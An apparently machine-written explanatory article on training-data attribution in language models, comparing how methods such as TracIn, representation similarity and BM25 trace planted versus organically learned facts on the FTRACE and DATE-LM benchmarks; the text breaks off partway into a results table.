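# Measured gaps in attribution accuracy between injected and organically acquired facts

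## Planted facts, organic facts and the methods that trace them

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples led a machine-learning model to a particular output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, define it as measuring the influence of each training entity (usually a document, sometimes a single word or a whole data source) on some behaviour of the model. When that behaviour is a language model stating a fact, attribution is usually called fact tracing. If a model completes "Mishal Husain works for" with "the BBC", fact tracing looks for the documents that taught it to do so. Such a trace could show whether the training data supports an answer, where a mistake came from, or which text to delete when a model has learned something it should not have.

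It is hard to check whether a fact has been traced to the right training text, because language models are trained on enormous collections of text and no record exists of which sentence taught the model which fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed taking facts that a model cannot yet state, writing them into training examples, and training the model further until it has memorised them. With a few caveats, the researchers then know the sources and can count how often an attribution method finds them.

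A method that picks the planted document out of thousands of others might trace facts learned from ordinary text just as well, or its success might mostly reflect how clean the planted text was. Ordinary facts appear in many wordings, neighbouring sentences contain clues to them, and the model may have been trained on them long before the experiment began. The evidence comes from studies that run the same methods on both kinds of fact.

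### Three kinds of fact

A planted fact is an invented or deliberately altered fact that researchers put into training data so that they know its source. Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities identified only by number and related them at random, which gives queries such as "entity-3300 was written in" with the answer "entity-CMXCVII". Each entity has four spellings, two with Arabic and two with Roman numerals, to make a plain word search less effective. No model can have seen these facts in earlier training, and no other fact implies them. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered real facts instead. One of their training examples gives Canada, in place of Italy, as the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created. The model may already have learned the true version of an altered fact, which training then has to overcome.

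An organic fact is a real-world fact stated in ordinary text that nobody wrote for the experiment. One example is that Mishal Husain works for the BBC. Akyürek and colleagues count an encyclopedia sentence about *Star Spell*, a BBC series in which Husain took over as word pronouncer, as one source for this fact. The sentence never says outright who employs Husain, and much organic evidence is similarly indirect.

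Fine-tune-learned facts fall between the two. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of text, and a fine-tune-learned fact is an organic fact that the model got wrong before fine-tuning on natural text and right afterwards. It is not obvious whether a model that gives an answer with 10% probability has learned it, so Akyürek and colleagues set a precise rule. The right answer must be missing from the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and in first place afterwards. For example, the fact that Kenneth Leighton plays piano counts as fine-tune-learned if "piano" is not among the model's first three guesses for completing "Kenneth Leighton plays" before fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, but is its first guess afterwards.

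The category is useful because it partly narrows down when the learning happened. The model in that study, mT5, had already been pretrained on a corpus that included all of Wikipedia. The right answer may have ranked just below third before fine-tuning, in which case the model learned the fact mostly from the earlier text and fine-tuning only raised the answer's rank slightly.

A "proponent" is a training example that the test counts as a true source of the queried fact. For planted facts, researchers know the proponents from how they built the data. For organic facts, somebody has to decide which sentences express the fact. Akyürek and colleagues used a corpus with semi-automatic annotations, which they warn contain errors. The annotations also cover mostly literal statements. A model might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu, and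 a method that correctly returned this sentence would be marked wrong. A low score on organic facts can therefore come from the labels as well as from the method.

### Scores built from gradients

Most attribution methods use two quantities. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ gives the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Let $z$ be a training document and $z_q$ the query, for example the Husain prompt and its answer.

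The influence function, an older tool from statistics, estimates how the query loss would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. The derivation takes two steps. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the loss on $z$ in the training objective. The parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the objective then shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

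Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the rate at which the query loss responds to the parameters gives the influence:

$$I(z,z_q) = -\,\nabla L(z_q,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse Hessian converts the document gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. The query gradient then converts that change into a change in the query loss. A strongly negative value means that extra weight on the document would improve the model on the query, as a proponent should. Removing the document from a training set of $n$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that the query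 loss changes by $-I/n$.

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss (a single bowl with one lowest point) and training that reaches the bottom, but neither assumption holds for large neural networks such as language models. The Hessian is also far too big to use directly, with more than 300 quadrillion entries for the 580-million-parameter version of mT5 that Akyürek and colleagues tested. Every practical version is therefore an approximation, and Deng and colleagues consider it an open question whether the resulting scores still estimate the effect of removing a document or measure something else.

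TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. When plain gradient descent takes a step on document $z$ with step size $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$. To a first approximation the query loss then falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these drops over every step that used $z$ gives the document's total credit. Nobody stores the parameters at every step, so in practice the sum runs over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

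$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_q) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z_q,\theta_c)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_c).$$

High positive scores now mark helpful documents. With a single checkpoint, the score reduces to one dot product, which Jiao and colleagues list as Grad-Dot. The influence function concerns how the final model would differ if the training set changed, whereas TracIn measures how much each document contributed to progress during the actual training run. TracIn therefore depends on the training procedure. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which language model developers rarely use, and Akyürek and colleagues got better results when they rescaled the gradients as their optimiser had.

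All these products shrink when the model already predicts the answer confidently, because the query gradient is then close to zero. This effect is called saturation.

Dot products have another weakness, which a small example makes plain. Take a model with two parameters and a query gradient of (1, 0). Document A has the gradient (0.6, 0.1), which points almost exactly the same way. Document B has the gradient (2, 10), which is large and points mostly elsewhere. The dot products are 0.6 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks first merely because its gradient is long. Unusual documents often have long gradients and can crowd the top of every ranking. The common remedy is to divide by the lengths, which replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

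$$\cos(z,z_q) = \frac{\nabla L(z_q,\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_q,\theta)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert}.$$

Document A now scores 0.99 and document B 0.20. However, the score no longer estimates a change in loss, because it keeps each gradient's direction and discards its size. Akyürek and colleagues use "TracIn" for the version that sums cosines over checkpoints, and Jiao and colleagues call the single-checkpoint version Grad-Sim.

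Five further methods, all of which appear in attribution studies of language models, modify these formulas:

- EK-FAC keeps the influence function but approximates the curvature matrix one layer at a time, building each block from two much smaller matrices whose inverses are affordable.
- DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inverting in the curvature term, after which only dot products between gradients remain to compute.
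- LESS takes the cosine of gradients after rescaling each component by its typical size and projecting the result into a smaller space.
- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, compresses the gradients with a random matrix, applies a removal formula known from logistic regression, and averages over several trained models.
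- TrackStar rescales and compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature, and brings each to unit length before taking the dot product.

Most of these methods differ in whether they correct for curvature and whether they remove the effect of gradient length. EK-FAC and DataInf only correct for curvature, Grad-Sim only removes the effect of gradient length, TrackStar does both, and Grad-Dot does neither.

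### Scores built from activations and from words

Representation similarity dispenses with gradients. As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The method runs the query and the document through the model, takes the activations $h$ from some layer, and compares them by the cosine

$$\text{RepSim}(z,z_q) = \frac{h(z)^{\top}h(z_q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(z_q)\rVert}.$$

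Implementations differ in where they read the activations. Akyürek and colleagues average over the positions in the text and try several layers, while Jiao and colleagues use the last layer at the last word fragment. The formula contains no term for training, so two passages about the same presenter will have similar activations whether or not the model learned anything from either. Jiao and colleagues therefore class the method as a baseline rather than as attribution proper.

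Similarity may still indicate influence, but this needs testing. Park and colleagues trained networks on random halves of a training set and checked whether attribution scores predicted how the networks' outputs differed. On their image and language classification tasks, neither representation similarity nor the older influence-function estimators predicted the differences well.

BM25 does not use the model at all. It is a standard formula from text search that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Leaving aside a constant that the variant in Akyürek and colleagues' study adds, it reads

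$$\text{BM25}(z,z_q)=\sum_{t\in z_q}\log\!\left(\frac{N+1}{N_t}\right)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell(z)}{\bar{\ell}}\right)+f(z,t)}.$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is the number of documents and $N_t$ is the number that contain $t$, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a surname found in ten of them gets a weight of about 11.5, against 0.7 for a word found in half of them. The second factor grows with $f(z,t)$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but each repetition adds less than the one before. The ratio of the document's length $\ell(z)$ to the average length $\bar{\ell}$ keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set the strength of these two effects.

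BM25, a word search, is hard to compare with attribution methods because it doesn't use the model. It often finds the document that states a fact, since that document usually names the people and places involved, but it would return the same list for a model that had never seen the document. A high BM25 score on a fact-tracing test therefore shows that the sources are easy to find by their words, but not whether the model learned anything from them.

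### Measuring a ranking

Each of these methods ranks the training documents from most to least likely source. For example, a method might place a query's three proponents at ranks 2, 3 and 40.

The reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first proponent, here 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries. If a second query has its first proponent at rank 1, the MRR over the two is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Reciprocal rank ignores every proponent after the first, so proponents at ranks 2, 900 and 4,000 would also give 0.5.

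Recall@k is the share of a query's proponents that appear among the top k documents. In the example, Recall@10 is 2/3 because two of the three proponents are in the first ten, and Recall@50 is 1. Recall@k shows whether a method finds most of the sources or only one, which matters to anyone who wants to delete a fact rather than just document it.

When a query has $m$ proponents and $m$ is larger than $k$, Recall@k cannot exceed $k/m$, because the top $k$ places hold at most $k$ proponents. In Akyürek and colleagues' results on planted facts, TracIn filled 99.5% of its top ten places with proponents, yet its Recall@10 was 8.02%. Those two figures imply about 124 proponents per query (the paper's own summary of the data gives 62), and with 124 proponents no method can exceed about 8.1%. The low recall therefore reflects the ceiling and is not evidence of poor retrieval. It is also not directly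 comparable with Recall@10 on a set of facts with fewer proponents each, because much of the difference would come from the number of proponents.

### What a fair comparison would look like

The accuracy gap is a method's score on planted facts minus its score on organic facts, using the same measure. For example, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.9 on planted facts and 0.6 on organic ones gives a gap of 0.3. To conclude that the origin of the facts caused this gap, an experimenter would have to hold everything else constant.

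An ideal experiment would train one model on a corpus containing matched pairs of organic and planted facts. The organic fact might be a real presenter's employer, supported by sixty ordinary sentences. For the planted fact, the researchers would write sixty sentences of the same length, style and directness about an invented presenter and broadcaster, and spread them over the same stretch of training. They would query both facts with the same prompt, keep the pairs that the model answers correctly and with similar confidence, and rank the whole corpus with every attribution method. The following conditions would have to match within each pair.

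| Condition | Effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Model and stage of training | Gradients and activations change during training, so scores shift for reasons unrelated to the fact |
| Number of documents ranked | Fewer wrong candidates move the first proponent up and raise MRR |
| Proponents per fact | More proponents make an early hit likelier and lower the ceiling on Recall@k |
| Wording of queries and documents | Shared words favour BM25 and representation similarity |
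| Confidence of the model's answer | Confident answers leave weak gradients to compare |
| Quality of the proponent labels | A correct find counts as an error where a label is missing |

Some of these conditions are hard to control. Akyürek and colleagues tried to compare facts their model learned during pretraining with facts it learned during fine-tuning, and found that the pretraining facts had on average 2.5 times as many proponents. This is expected, since a model tends to learn frequently mentioned facts first. They concluded that the time at which a model learns a fact is hard to vary without changing other statistics, and that comparing the two groups' scores directly may not be informative.

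A second, conceptual difficulty is that a fact is organic partly because the model has already been trained on related text and other sentences imply the fact indirectly. An experimenter who matched these features too, by surrounding the invented presenter with years of invented news coverage, would have planted something close to an organic fact, and the gap might well vanish. It therefore makes sense to control for the number of proponents, the size of the corpus and the style of the query, and to vary prior exposure and indirect evidence one at a time as possible causes of the gap. The labels need a separate check, and the most direct is to delete the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see whether it loses the fact.

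Where a study falls short of this design, BM25 can serve as a rough control. It doesn't use the model, so a gap in its scores can only come from the texts, the queries and the labels. If a gradient method and BM25 both score 0.3 lower in MRR on organic facts than on planted ones, the organic sources are probably harder to find by any method, or their labels are worse. If only the gradient method's score drops, that is better evidence of a weakness in the method itself. The control is imperfect because wording affects gradients and word counts differently, but it needs no extra training run. Akyürek and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both report BM25 scores on their planted and their real facts.

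## The first paired test, with real and invented facts in FTRACE

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues published FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, with one half made up of organic facts and the other of planted facts. On the planted facts, TracIn ranked a true source first for every query in the sample. On the organic facts, its mean reciprocal rank was less than half as high, and BM25 beat it by a wide margin. Differences between the two halves other than the origin of the facts, including how the researchers built them, could account for part of that drop.

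### Two sets of facts

FTRACE-TREx contains the organic facts. Its training text comes from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts whose sentences are labelled with the facts they express. Akyürek and colleagues turned each labelled fact into two fill-in-the-blank examples, one missing the subject and one missing the object. The *Star Spell* sentence, for instance, appears once without "BBC" and once without "Mishal Husain", and the model learns to supply the missing words.

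The queries come from LAMA, an older set of test questions written from templates. One example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* is a query about where Paul Ehrlich used to work, and the answer is Frankfurt. A training example counts as a proponent if its sentence is labeled with the queried fact. A sentence still contains the evidence when a different word is blanked out, so the scoring treats all versions of a sentence as one document and uses their highest score.

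FTRACE-Synth contains the invented facts. It randomly links 5,000 numbered entities through 37 relations from T-REx. Each relation has two wordings, such as "died in" and "passed away in". Every training example combines two facts to imitate the density of encyclopedia sentences. One example states that entity-MMCLXXIV is the official language of something and that CMXCVII-entity is the writing place of something else.

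| | FTRACE-TREx (organic) | FTRACE-Synth (planted) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,560,453 | 3,190,000 |
| Distinct facts in the training examples | 552,381 | 50,000 |
| Relations in the training examples | 488 | 37 |
| Queries | 31,479 | 10,000 |
| Different answers to the queries | 2,266 | 5,000 |
| Wording | Encyclopedia prose | Templates, two per relation |

Akyürek and colleagues added the planted set for two reasons. The model may know many organic facts before fine-tuning, in which case the fine-tuning text did not teach them and a good attribution method should not return it. Organic queries also share many words with their sources, which helps BM25. The planted set rules out the first problem and reduces the second.

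### The model and the shortlist

The model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters and learns by filling gaps in text. Before fine-tuning, it had the right answer among its first three guesses for 24.3% of the organic queries. Fine-tuning on the organic examples raised this to 47.4%. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the planted facts, went from zero to 81% on those facts. The main results cover only facts the model learned during fine-tuning, and they come from small samples, with three random draws of 200 queries for organic facts and two for planted facts.

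These are 2022 results on one model that is very small by current standards. Akyürek and colleagues warn that other architectures or training data could give substantially different findings. However, BM25 still led when Jiao and colleagues later tested two models of about a billion parameters on a reduced version of the organic set.

Computing gradients was too slow to rank the whole training set. Scoring a few hundred examples for one query took about 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and at that rate all 1.56 million would take roughly six weeks per query. The researchers therefore ranked a shortlist, which they assembled afresh for each query from four groups:

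- every labelled proponent of the fact;
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query;
- 100 random examples of any kind.

The researchers included the third group because they had noticed that attribution methods tend to return examples with the same answer as the query, whatever fact those examples state. For the Husain query, this group would contain other sentences with "BBC" blanked out, most of them unrelated to Husain.

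The scores of the model-based methods, TracIn and representation similarity, are upper limits because they come from ranking a shortlist. The shortlist always contains the proponents but leaves out more than a million wrong candidates, any of which might have ranked above them. BM25's score is the same as it would be on the full set, because its top-ranked candidates are all on the list. A full ranking could therefore only widen BM25's lead on organic facts, while the model-based methods' lead on planted facts is less certain. The accuracy gap itself could move either way, since a full ranking might lower a method's planted score, its organic score or both.

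Akyürek and colleagues tuned the model-based methods and reported the best combination of layers for each, but left BM25 at its default settings. This advantage also makes the model-based methods' shortfall on organically acquired facts more credible.

### Scores on planted and organic facts

The paper reports mean reciprocal rank (MRR) multiplied by 100. TracIn scored 100.0 on planted facts and 48.6 on organic ones. Representation similarity fell from 99.6 to 64.3, and BM25 from 87.7 to 77.6. Combining TracIn and representation similarity by adding their scores gave 100.0 on planted facts and 58.5 on organic ones.

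TracIn can also run on copies of the model saved early in pretraining, before any fine-tuning. On organic facts this version did better, scoring 62.4. Combined with representation similarity it reached 67.7, the best result of any model-based method but ten points behind BM25. The improvement is odd because the queries were chosen for being answered correctly only after fine-tuning, yet copies saved before fine-tuning were better at identifying the right examples. Akyürek and colleagues suspect saturation. The early copies may instead respond mainly to resemblance between texts, which would find many proponents without tracing any learning. The pretraining corpus also included Wikipedia, so some of the credit may reflect earlier training on the same sentences.

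The paper's sample rankings suggest how TracIn goes wrong. For the query about what Kenneth Leighton plays, its top three results concern a pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and the Leighton Road Evangelical Church. All three share a name with the query, but none mentions the composer. For the Husain query, TracIn ranks the *Star Spell* sentence first, followed by sentences about two other people called Husain. Representation similarity also ranks the *Star Spell* sentence first, but its second result is about a BBC sitcom, which matches the answer but not the person.

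A separate set of scores is consistent with these examples. When a sentence counts as a hit if it contains only one of the fact's two entities, TracIn scores 99.5 for one entity and 88.7 for the other. It usually finds text that mentions one of the entities but has trouble finding text that mentions both.

For one of the two planted queries that the paper illustrates, none of TracIn's top three choices is a proponent, which is inconsistent with the headline result of a perfect MRR. This example must come from outside the scored sample or from another configuration of TracIn.

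### Why recall cannot be compared

TracIn appears to do better on organic facts when measured by recall@10, scoring 56.0% against 8.0% on planted ones, but the highest possible score on the planted set is about 8.1% if each query has around 124 proponents, as calculated earlier. The size of the training set supports 124 over the 62 in the paper's summary, because 3.19 million examples with two facts each, spread over 50,000 facts, make about 128 examples per fact.

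The organic queries in the sample must have far fewer proponents than the paper's average of 83. If they all had the same number of proponents, that number could be at most 16, because the highest Recall@10 on them in the paper's main results is 61.7%. The average of 83 covers all organic queries, including those about famous facts that the model already knew, and it counts each blanked-out version of a sentence separately.

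This difference also affects MRR, because the shortlists have nearly the same number of fillers. A planted query has about 124 proponents on a list of at most 424, so nearly three in ten candidates are correct, compared with about one in twenty for an organic query with 16 proponents. A random ranking would therefore reach a proponent much sooner on the planted query's list.

### Correcting for easy points

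Akyürek and colleagues report a baseline that helps adjust for this. It scores every example one if it has the same answer as the query and zero otherwise. For the Husain query, it would rank all the "BBC" examples first, in no particular order. This crude rule scores 36.5 on planted facts and 14.5 on organic facts, so a method can get more than a third of the maximum score on planted facts without any tracing.

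A simple correction measures how much of the remaining distance a method covers:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{100 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline then scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On organic facts, TracIn scores (48.56 − 14.50)/(100 − 14.50) = 34.06/85.50, or about 0.40. On planted facts it scores 1.00, because a perfect raw score converts to 1 whatever the baseline. The corrected gap is therefore 0.60.

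| Method | Planted MRR | Organic MRR | Planted, corrected | Organic, corrected | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 100.0 | 48.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints for organic facts | 100.0 | 62.4 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Representation similarity | 99.6 | 64.3 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| BM25 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Same-answer baseline | 36.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

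The 0.44 figure needs some care because it compares fine-tuning checkpoints for planted facts with pretraining checkpoints for organic facts. The paper reports no result for planted facts using pretraining checkpoints.

The correction widens the gaps for the model-based methods and narrows BM25's. Without it, the gaps would be 0.51 for TracIn, 0.35 for representation similarity and 0.10 for BM25. The correction leaves TracIn's perfect score on planted facts unchanged but lowers its score on organic ones. It lowers BM25's score more on planted facts, where more points were easy to get.

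Research on predicting missing entries in databases of facts, where MRR is also the usual measure, offers a precedent for this kind of adjustment. In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) argue that raw MRR values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable, and they propose an index with the same form as the correction above. In one case, a model seemed to do better on a tiny dataset than on a much larger one, but the adjusted index reversed the order. However, their baseline is the expected score of a random ranking rather than the score of a rule that matches answers.

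A random ranking can also serve as a rough baseline here. Shuffling a list with 124 proponents among 424 candidates gives an expected MRR of about 51, which is higher than the same-answer rule scored on planted facts. With 16 proponents among 316 candidates, the expected MRR is about 16. Under these assumptions, the corrected gaps are 0.61 for TracIn, 0.42 for representation similarity and 0.02 for BM25. The choice of baseline therefore makes little difference to the model-based methods, but the random baseline leaves BM25 with almost no gap.

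Sampling error matters more for BM25 than for the others. The spread across query draws is about 0.05 for TracIn's corrected gap of 0.60 and about 0.03 for BM25's corrected gap of 0.07.

TracIn's gap is large under every setting the researchers report, but its exact size also depends on how TracIn is run. When they included the end-of-sequence marker in the text they used to compute gradients, TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints gained 5.5 points of MRR on organic facts, which would reduce its corrected gap to about 0.54. Its recall@10 rose by 13 points to roughly 69%, above BM25's 60.9%. The same change lowered MRR by almost 25 points for TracIn with pretraining checkpoints.

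### Facts learned during pretraining

Akyürek and colleagues also scored a group of organic facts that the model had learned during pretraining, before fine-tuning began. The model answered queries about these facts wrongly at one point in pretraining and correctly at a later point. If TracIn tracks the learning of a fact, it should attribute these facts more accurately with pretraining checkpoints than with fine-tuning checkpoints.

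Instead, TracIn scored higher in both groups with checkpoints from the stage in which, by the researchers' own test, the model had *not* learned the fact. On facts learned in pretraining, it scored 64.2 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 54.5 with pretraining checkpoints. On facts learned in fine-tuning, it scored 48.6 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 62.4 with pretraining checkpoints.

The method that loses most also changes, from TracIn on facts learned in fine-tuning to representation similarity on facts learned in pretraining. Representation similarity, taken from the fine-tuned model, fell to 51.2, while BM25 stayed at 77.6 and the same-answer baseline rose slightly to 15.8. Relative to the planted set, the corrected gap is now 0.43 for TracIn, 0.57 for representation similarity and 0.07 for BM25.

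Akyürek and colleagues' warning about comparing the two groups applies here because the facts learned in pretraining have on average 2.5 times as many proponents, which could explain some of TracIn's improvement. The extra proponents explain the whole pattern less convincingly, since representation similarity got worse on the same facts and BM25's accuracy did not change. The objection also doesn't apply to comparisons between checkpoints within each group, because the facts and their proponents stay the same. The two groups do show that the ranking of methods by accuracy gap depends on which organic facts the researchers select.

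### What else differs between the two sets

FTRACE-TREx and FTRACE-Synth differ in more than the origin of their facts. The planted text has two wordings per relation and no background detail, whereas an encyclopedia sentence may contain half a dozen other names and claims, all of which contribute to its gradient. The organic training set also has eleven times as many competing facts. Organic answers such as "piano" or "London" are common words that the model has seen in many other contexts, and the 31,479 organic queries have only 2,266 distinct answers. A planted answer is a numbered entity that belongs to about ten facts, so a method can narrow the search considerably just by matching the answer.

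The several spellings of each entity were meant to make the planted set hard for a word search. They did, but partly for the trivial reason that BM25 in this study splits text at spaces, so it treats "MMMDLXXVI-entity's" and "entity-MMMDLXXVI's" as two unrelated words. mT5 breaks words into smaller pieces, and the two spellings probably share most of them. The effect appears in one of the paper's examples, a query about the diplomacy of MMMDLXXVI-entity. The top result from representation similarity was a correct example with the reversed spelling, while BM25 ranked higher an example that had the exact spelling but gave the entity's profession.

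Some of the model-based methods' success on planted facts may therefore come from a finer kind of string matching. Both methods worked best on the model's first layer, the embedding layer, which turns word pieces into numbers, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of representation similarity's effectiveness comes from lexical similarity. String matching cannot explain everything, because an entity written in Arabic numerals shares almost nothing with the same entity written in Roman numerals. Testing a version of BM25 that worked on word pieces would have shown how much string matching explains.

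All this weakens BM25 as a control for the difficulty of the text. Its small gap is the net result of simple templates, which make planted sources easier to find, and varied spellings, which make them harder to find. If the spellings had not hurt BM25 and it had scored 100 on planted facts, its corrected gap would have been 0.26. Subtracting 0.26 from the other methods' corrected gaps still leaves 0.34 for TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints, but only 0.15 for representation similarity. The evidence for a weakness specific to the method is therefore considerably stronger for TracIn.

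The labels also differ. They are exact by construction on the planted set, but on the organic set they come from T-REx, where software produced them. *T-REx* explains that the software's basic assumption is that a sentence mentioning both entities of a known fact also expresses that fact. This often holds, but not always. In the paper's example, a passage says that David Bowie was born in London to his mother Margaret Mary, and the loosest version of the software labels it as evidence that Margaret Mary *died* in London.

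Elsahar and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 2,600 labels from three versions of the software. The workers accepted 97.8% of the labels from one version, 95.7% from another and 88% from the third. FTRACE-TREx probably depends at least partly on the 88% version, because it covers 488 relations and the 95.7% version covers only 336. FTRACE-TREx also needs the position of both entities in the sentence, and the 97.8% version does not record the subject's position. Errors in the 88% version are concentrated in certain relations. Only 40% of its labels for "capital" and 14% of those for "shares border with" were right.

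The sample record on the Hugging Face card has the same problem. Its sentence traces the name "Austroasiatic" to the Latin words for "south" and "Asia". The sentence is labeled with the facts that South Asia is part of Asia and lies on that continent, but it states neither.

Wrong labels of this kind can favor BM25 over TracIn. The software looks for sentences that mention both entities, and BM25, which is given the answer as well as the question, ranks such sentences highly for much the same reason. BM25 can therefore get credit for retrieving a sentence that names both entities without stating the fact, while TracIn is penalized for not retrieving it. Missing labels also put the model-based methods at a disadvantage if those methods find indirect evidence that shares few words with the query. The crowd workers judged only labels that the software had assigned, so their figures don't measure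 how many it missed.

A sentence may be correctly labelled as stating a fact even though the model learned that fact elsewhere. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed every labelled proponent of 50 organic facts from FTRACE-TREx and retrained a smaller mT5. Its accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points.

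## A second paired test, with altered and real facts in DATE-LM

FTRACE's comparison uses one small model and planted text that looks nothing like an encyclopedia. DATE-LM, a set of tests for attribution methods that Jiao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, allows a second comparison with newer models, more methods and planted facts about real people and places. On the two smaller models, every gradient method found more of the planted sources than BM25 did. On a sample of FTRACE's organic facts, the same methods did badly on the same models, and BM25 beat all of them by a wide margin.

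Jiao and colleagues report the organic scores in an appendix as evidence that FTRACE rewards word matching. Comparing these scores with the planted ones also gives an accuracy gap for seven methods. The share of that gap due to the origin of the facts depends on what each test counts as a source.

### Twenty entities with half their facts altered

Jiao and colleagues made the planted facts from short factual prompts that other researchers had written for work on editing facts inside language models. They picked 20 entities, such as Italy, and gathered the prompts that have one of them as the right answer. They held back a tenth of these prompts for testing. For each entity, they changed the answer in half of the remaining examples, always to the same wrong entity. Italy became Canada in the example about caciocavallo cheese, for instance, while other examples kept Italy as the answer. The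 training set has 5,473 examples, of which 3,000 are unrelated facts and 2,473 are about the chosen entities. Roughly 62 examples for each entity are altered.

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on this set: Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters each, and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They then ran each held-back prompt five times and used it as a query in the attribution test only if the model gave the planted wrong entity every time.

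One of these queries is about where Pietro Ferrero died. The right answer is Italy, but the fine-tuned model answers Canada. The caciocavallo example counts as a proponent of that answer, although it has nothing to do with Ferrero, because the proponents are the examples that trained the model to answer "Canada" where "Italy" would be right. In FTRACE, by contrast, a proponent is a sentence labelled as stating the queried fact.

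The models varied widely in how often they gave the planted answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave it on 43.6% of the held-back prompts, compared with 1.9% when its training left out the facts about these entities. Its share of right answers fell from 85.5% to 37.2%, so the altered examples overrode much of its existing knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B gave the planted answer 13.6% of the time and Pythia-1B 9.1%. Without the altered examples, the rate was at most 2.3%, so the models almost certainly learned these wrong answers during fine-tuning, which few tests on organic facts can establish with the same confidence.

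The published list of altered entities probably has its two columns swapped. As printed, it has only 17 different original entities, and Microsoft becomes Google in one row and Apple in another. Read from right to left, the list has 20 different originals and matches the caciocavallo example. The direction matters for scoring because, on this reading, three wrong answers each replace two entities. Google and Apple both become Microsoft, Italy and Australia both become Canada, and Moscow and Vienna both become Rome.

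### The same methods on FTRACE's organic facts

For the organic half of the comparison, Jiao and colleagues took 285 facts from FTRACE, with ten labelled proponents for each, and added 5,000 irrelevant examples. The training set has 6,708 examples, which leaves 1,708 besides the irrelevant ones. Giving each fact ten separate proponents would take 2,850, so many sentences must be proponents for more than one fact.

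FTRACE's examples have gaps in the middle of sentences, but Pythia and Llama generate text from left to right. Jiao and colleagues therefore began each prompt with an instruction to fill in the blank, followed by the sentence, and trained the models to produce the missing words. In one prompt, the missing words are the name of an American sitcom that ran on NBC for eleven seasons.

This test matches several conditions better than the first paired test did. The models, fine-tuning recipe and method implementations are the same for altered and real facts, and the two training sets are similar in size. Each method also ranks the whole training set, so a shortlist can't inflate the scores of the model-based methods.

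The planted and organic queries are poorly matched on prior knowledge. A planted query qualifies only if the model gives an answer it would hardly ever give without the altered examples, whereas an organic query qualifies if the fine-tuned model answers correctly, even if it could already do so before fine-tuning. The organic facts were therefore not necessarily learned during fine-tuning, and the model may have learned nothing from some of the labelled proponents.

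The number of queries is also smaller than 285 suggests. PerAsperaAd's *ftrace*, the Hugging Face description of the released organic data, lists 30 queries for Pythia-1B, 101 for Llama-3.2-1B and 30 for Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller Llama has more than three times as many as the larger one, for no stated reason. For the altered facts, PerAsperaAd's *Counterfact* lists 66, 36 and 115, in the same order. Given about 275 held-back prompts, the Llama counts fit the rates at which those models learned the planted answers, but Pythia-1B's rate of 9.1% would allow only about 25 queries.

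### Gaps for each method

The table gives every score that Jiao and colleagues report on the two sets of facts. A negative gap means the method did better on organic facts. EK-FAC and DataInf are missing for the largest model because they needed too much memory or computation.

| Model and method | Recall@50, planted | Recall@50, organic | Gap | MRR, planted | MRR, organic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
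| **Pythia-1B** | | | | | | |
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.780 | −0.475 | 0.771 | 0.680 | 0.091 |
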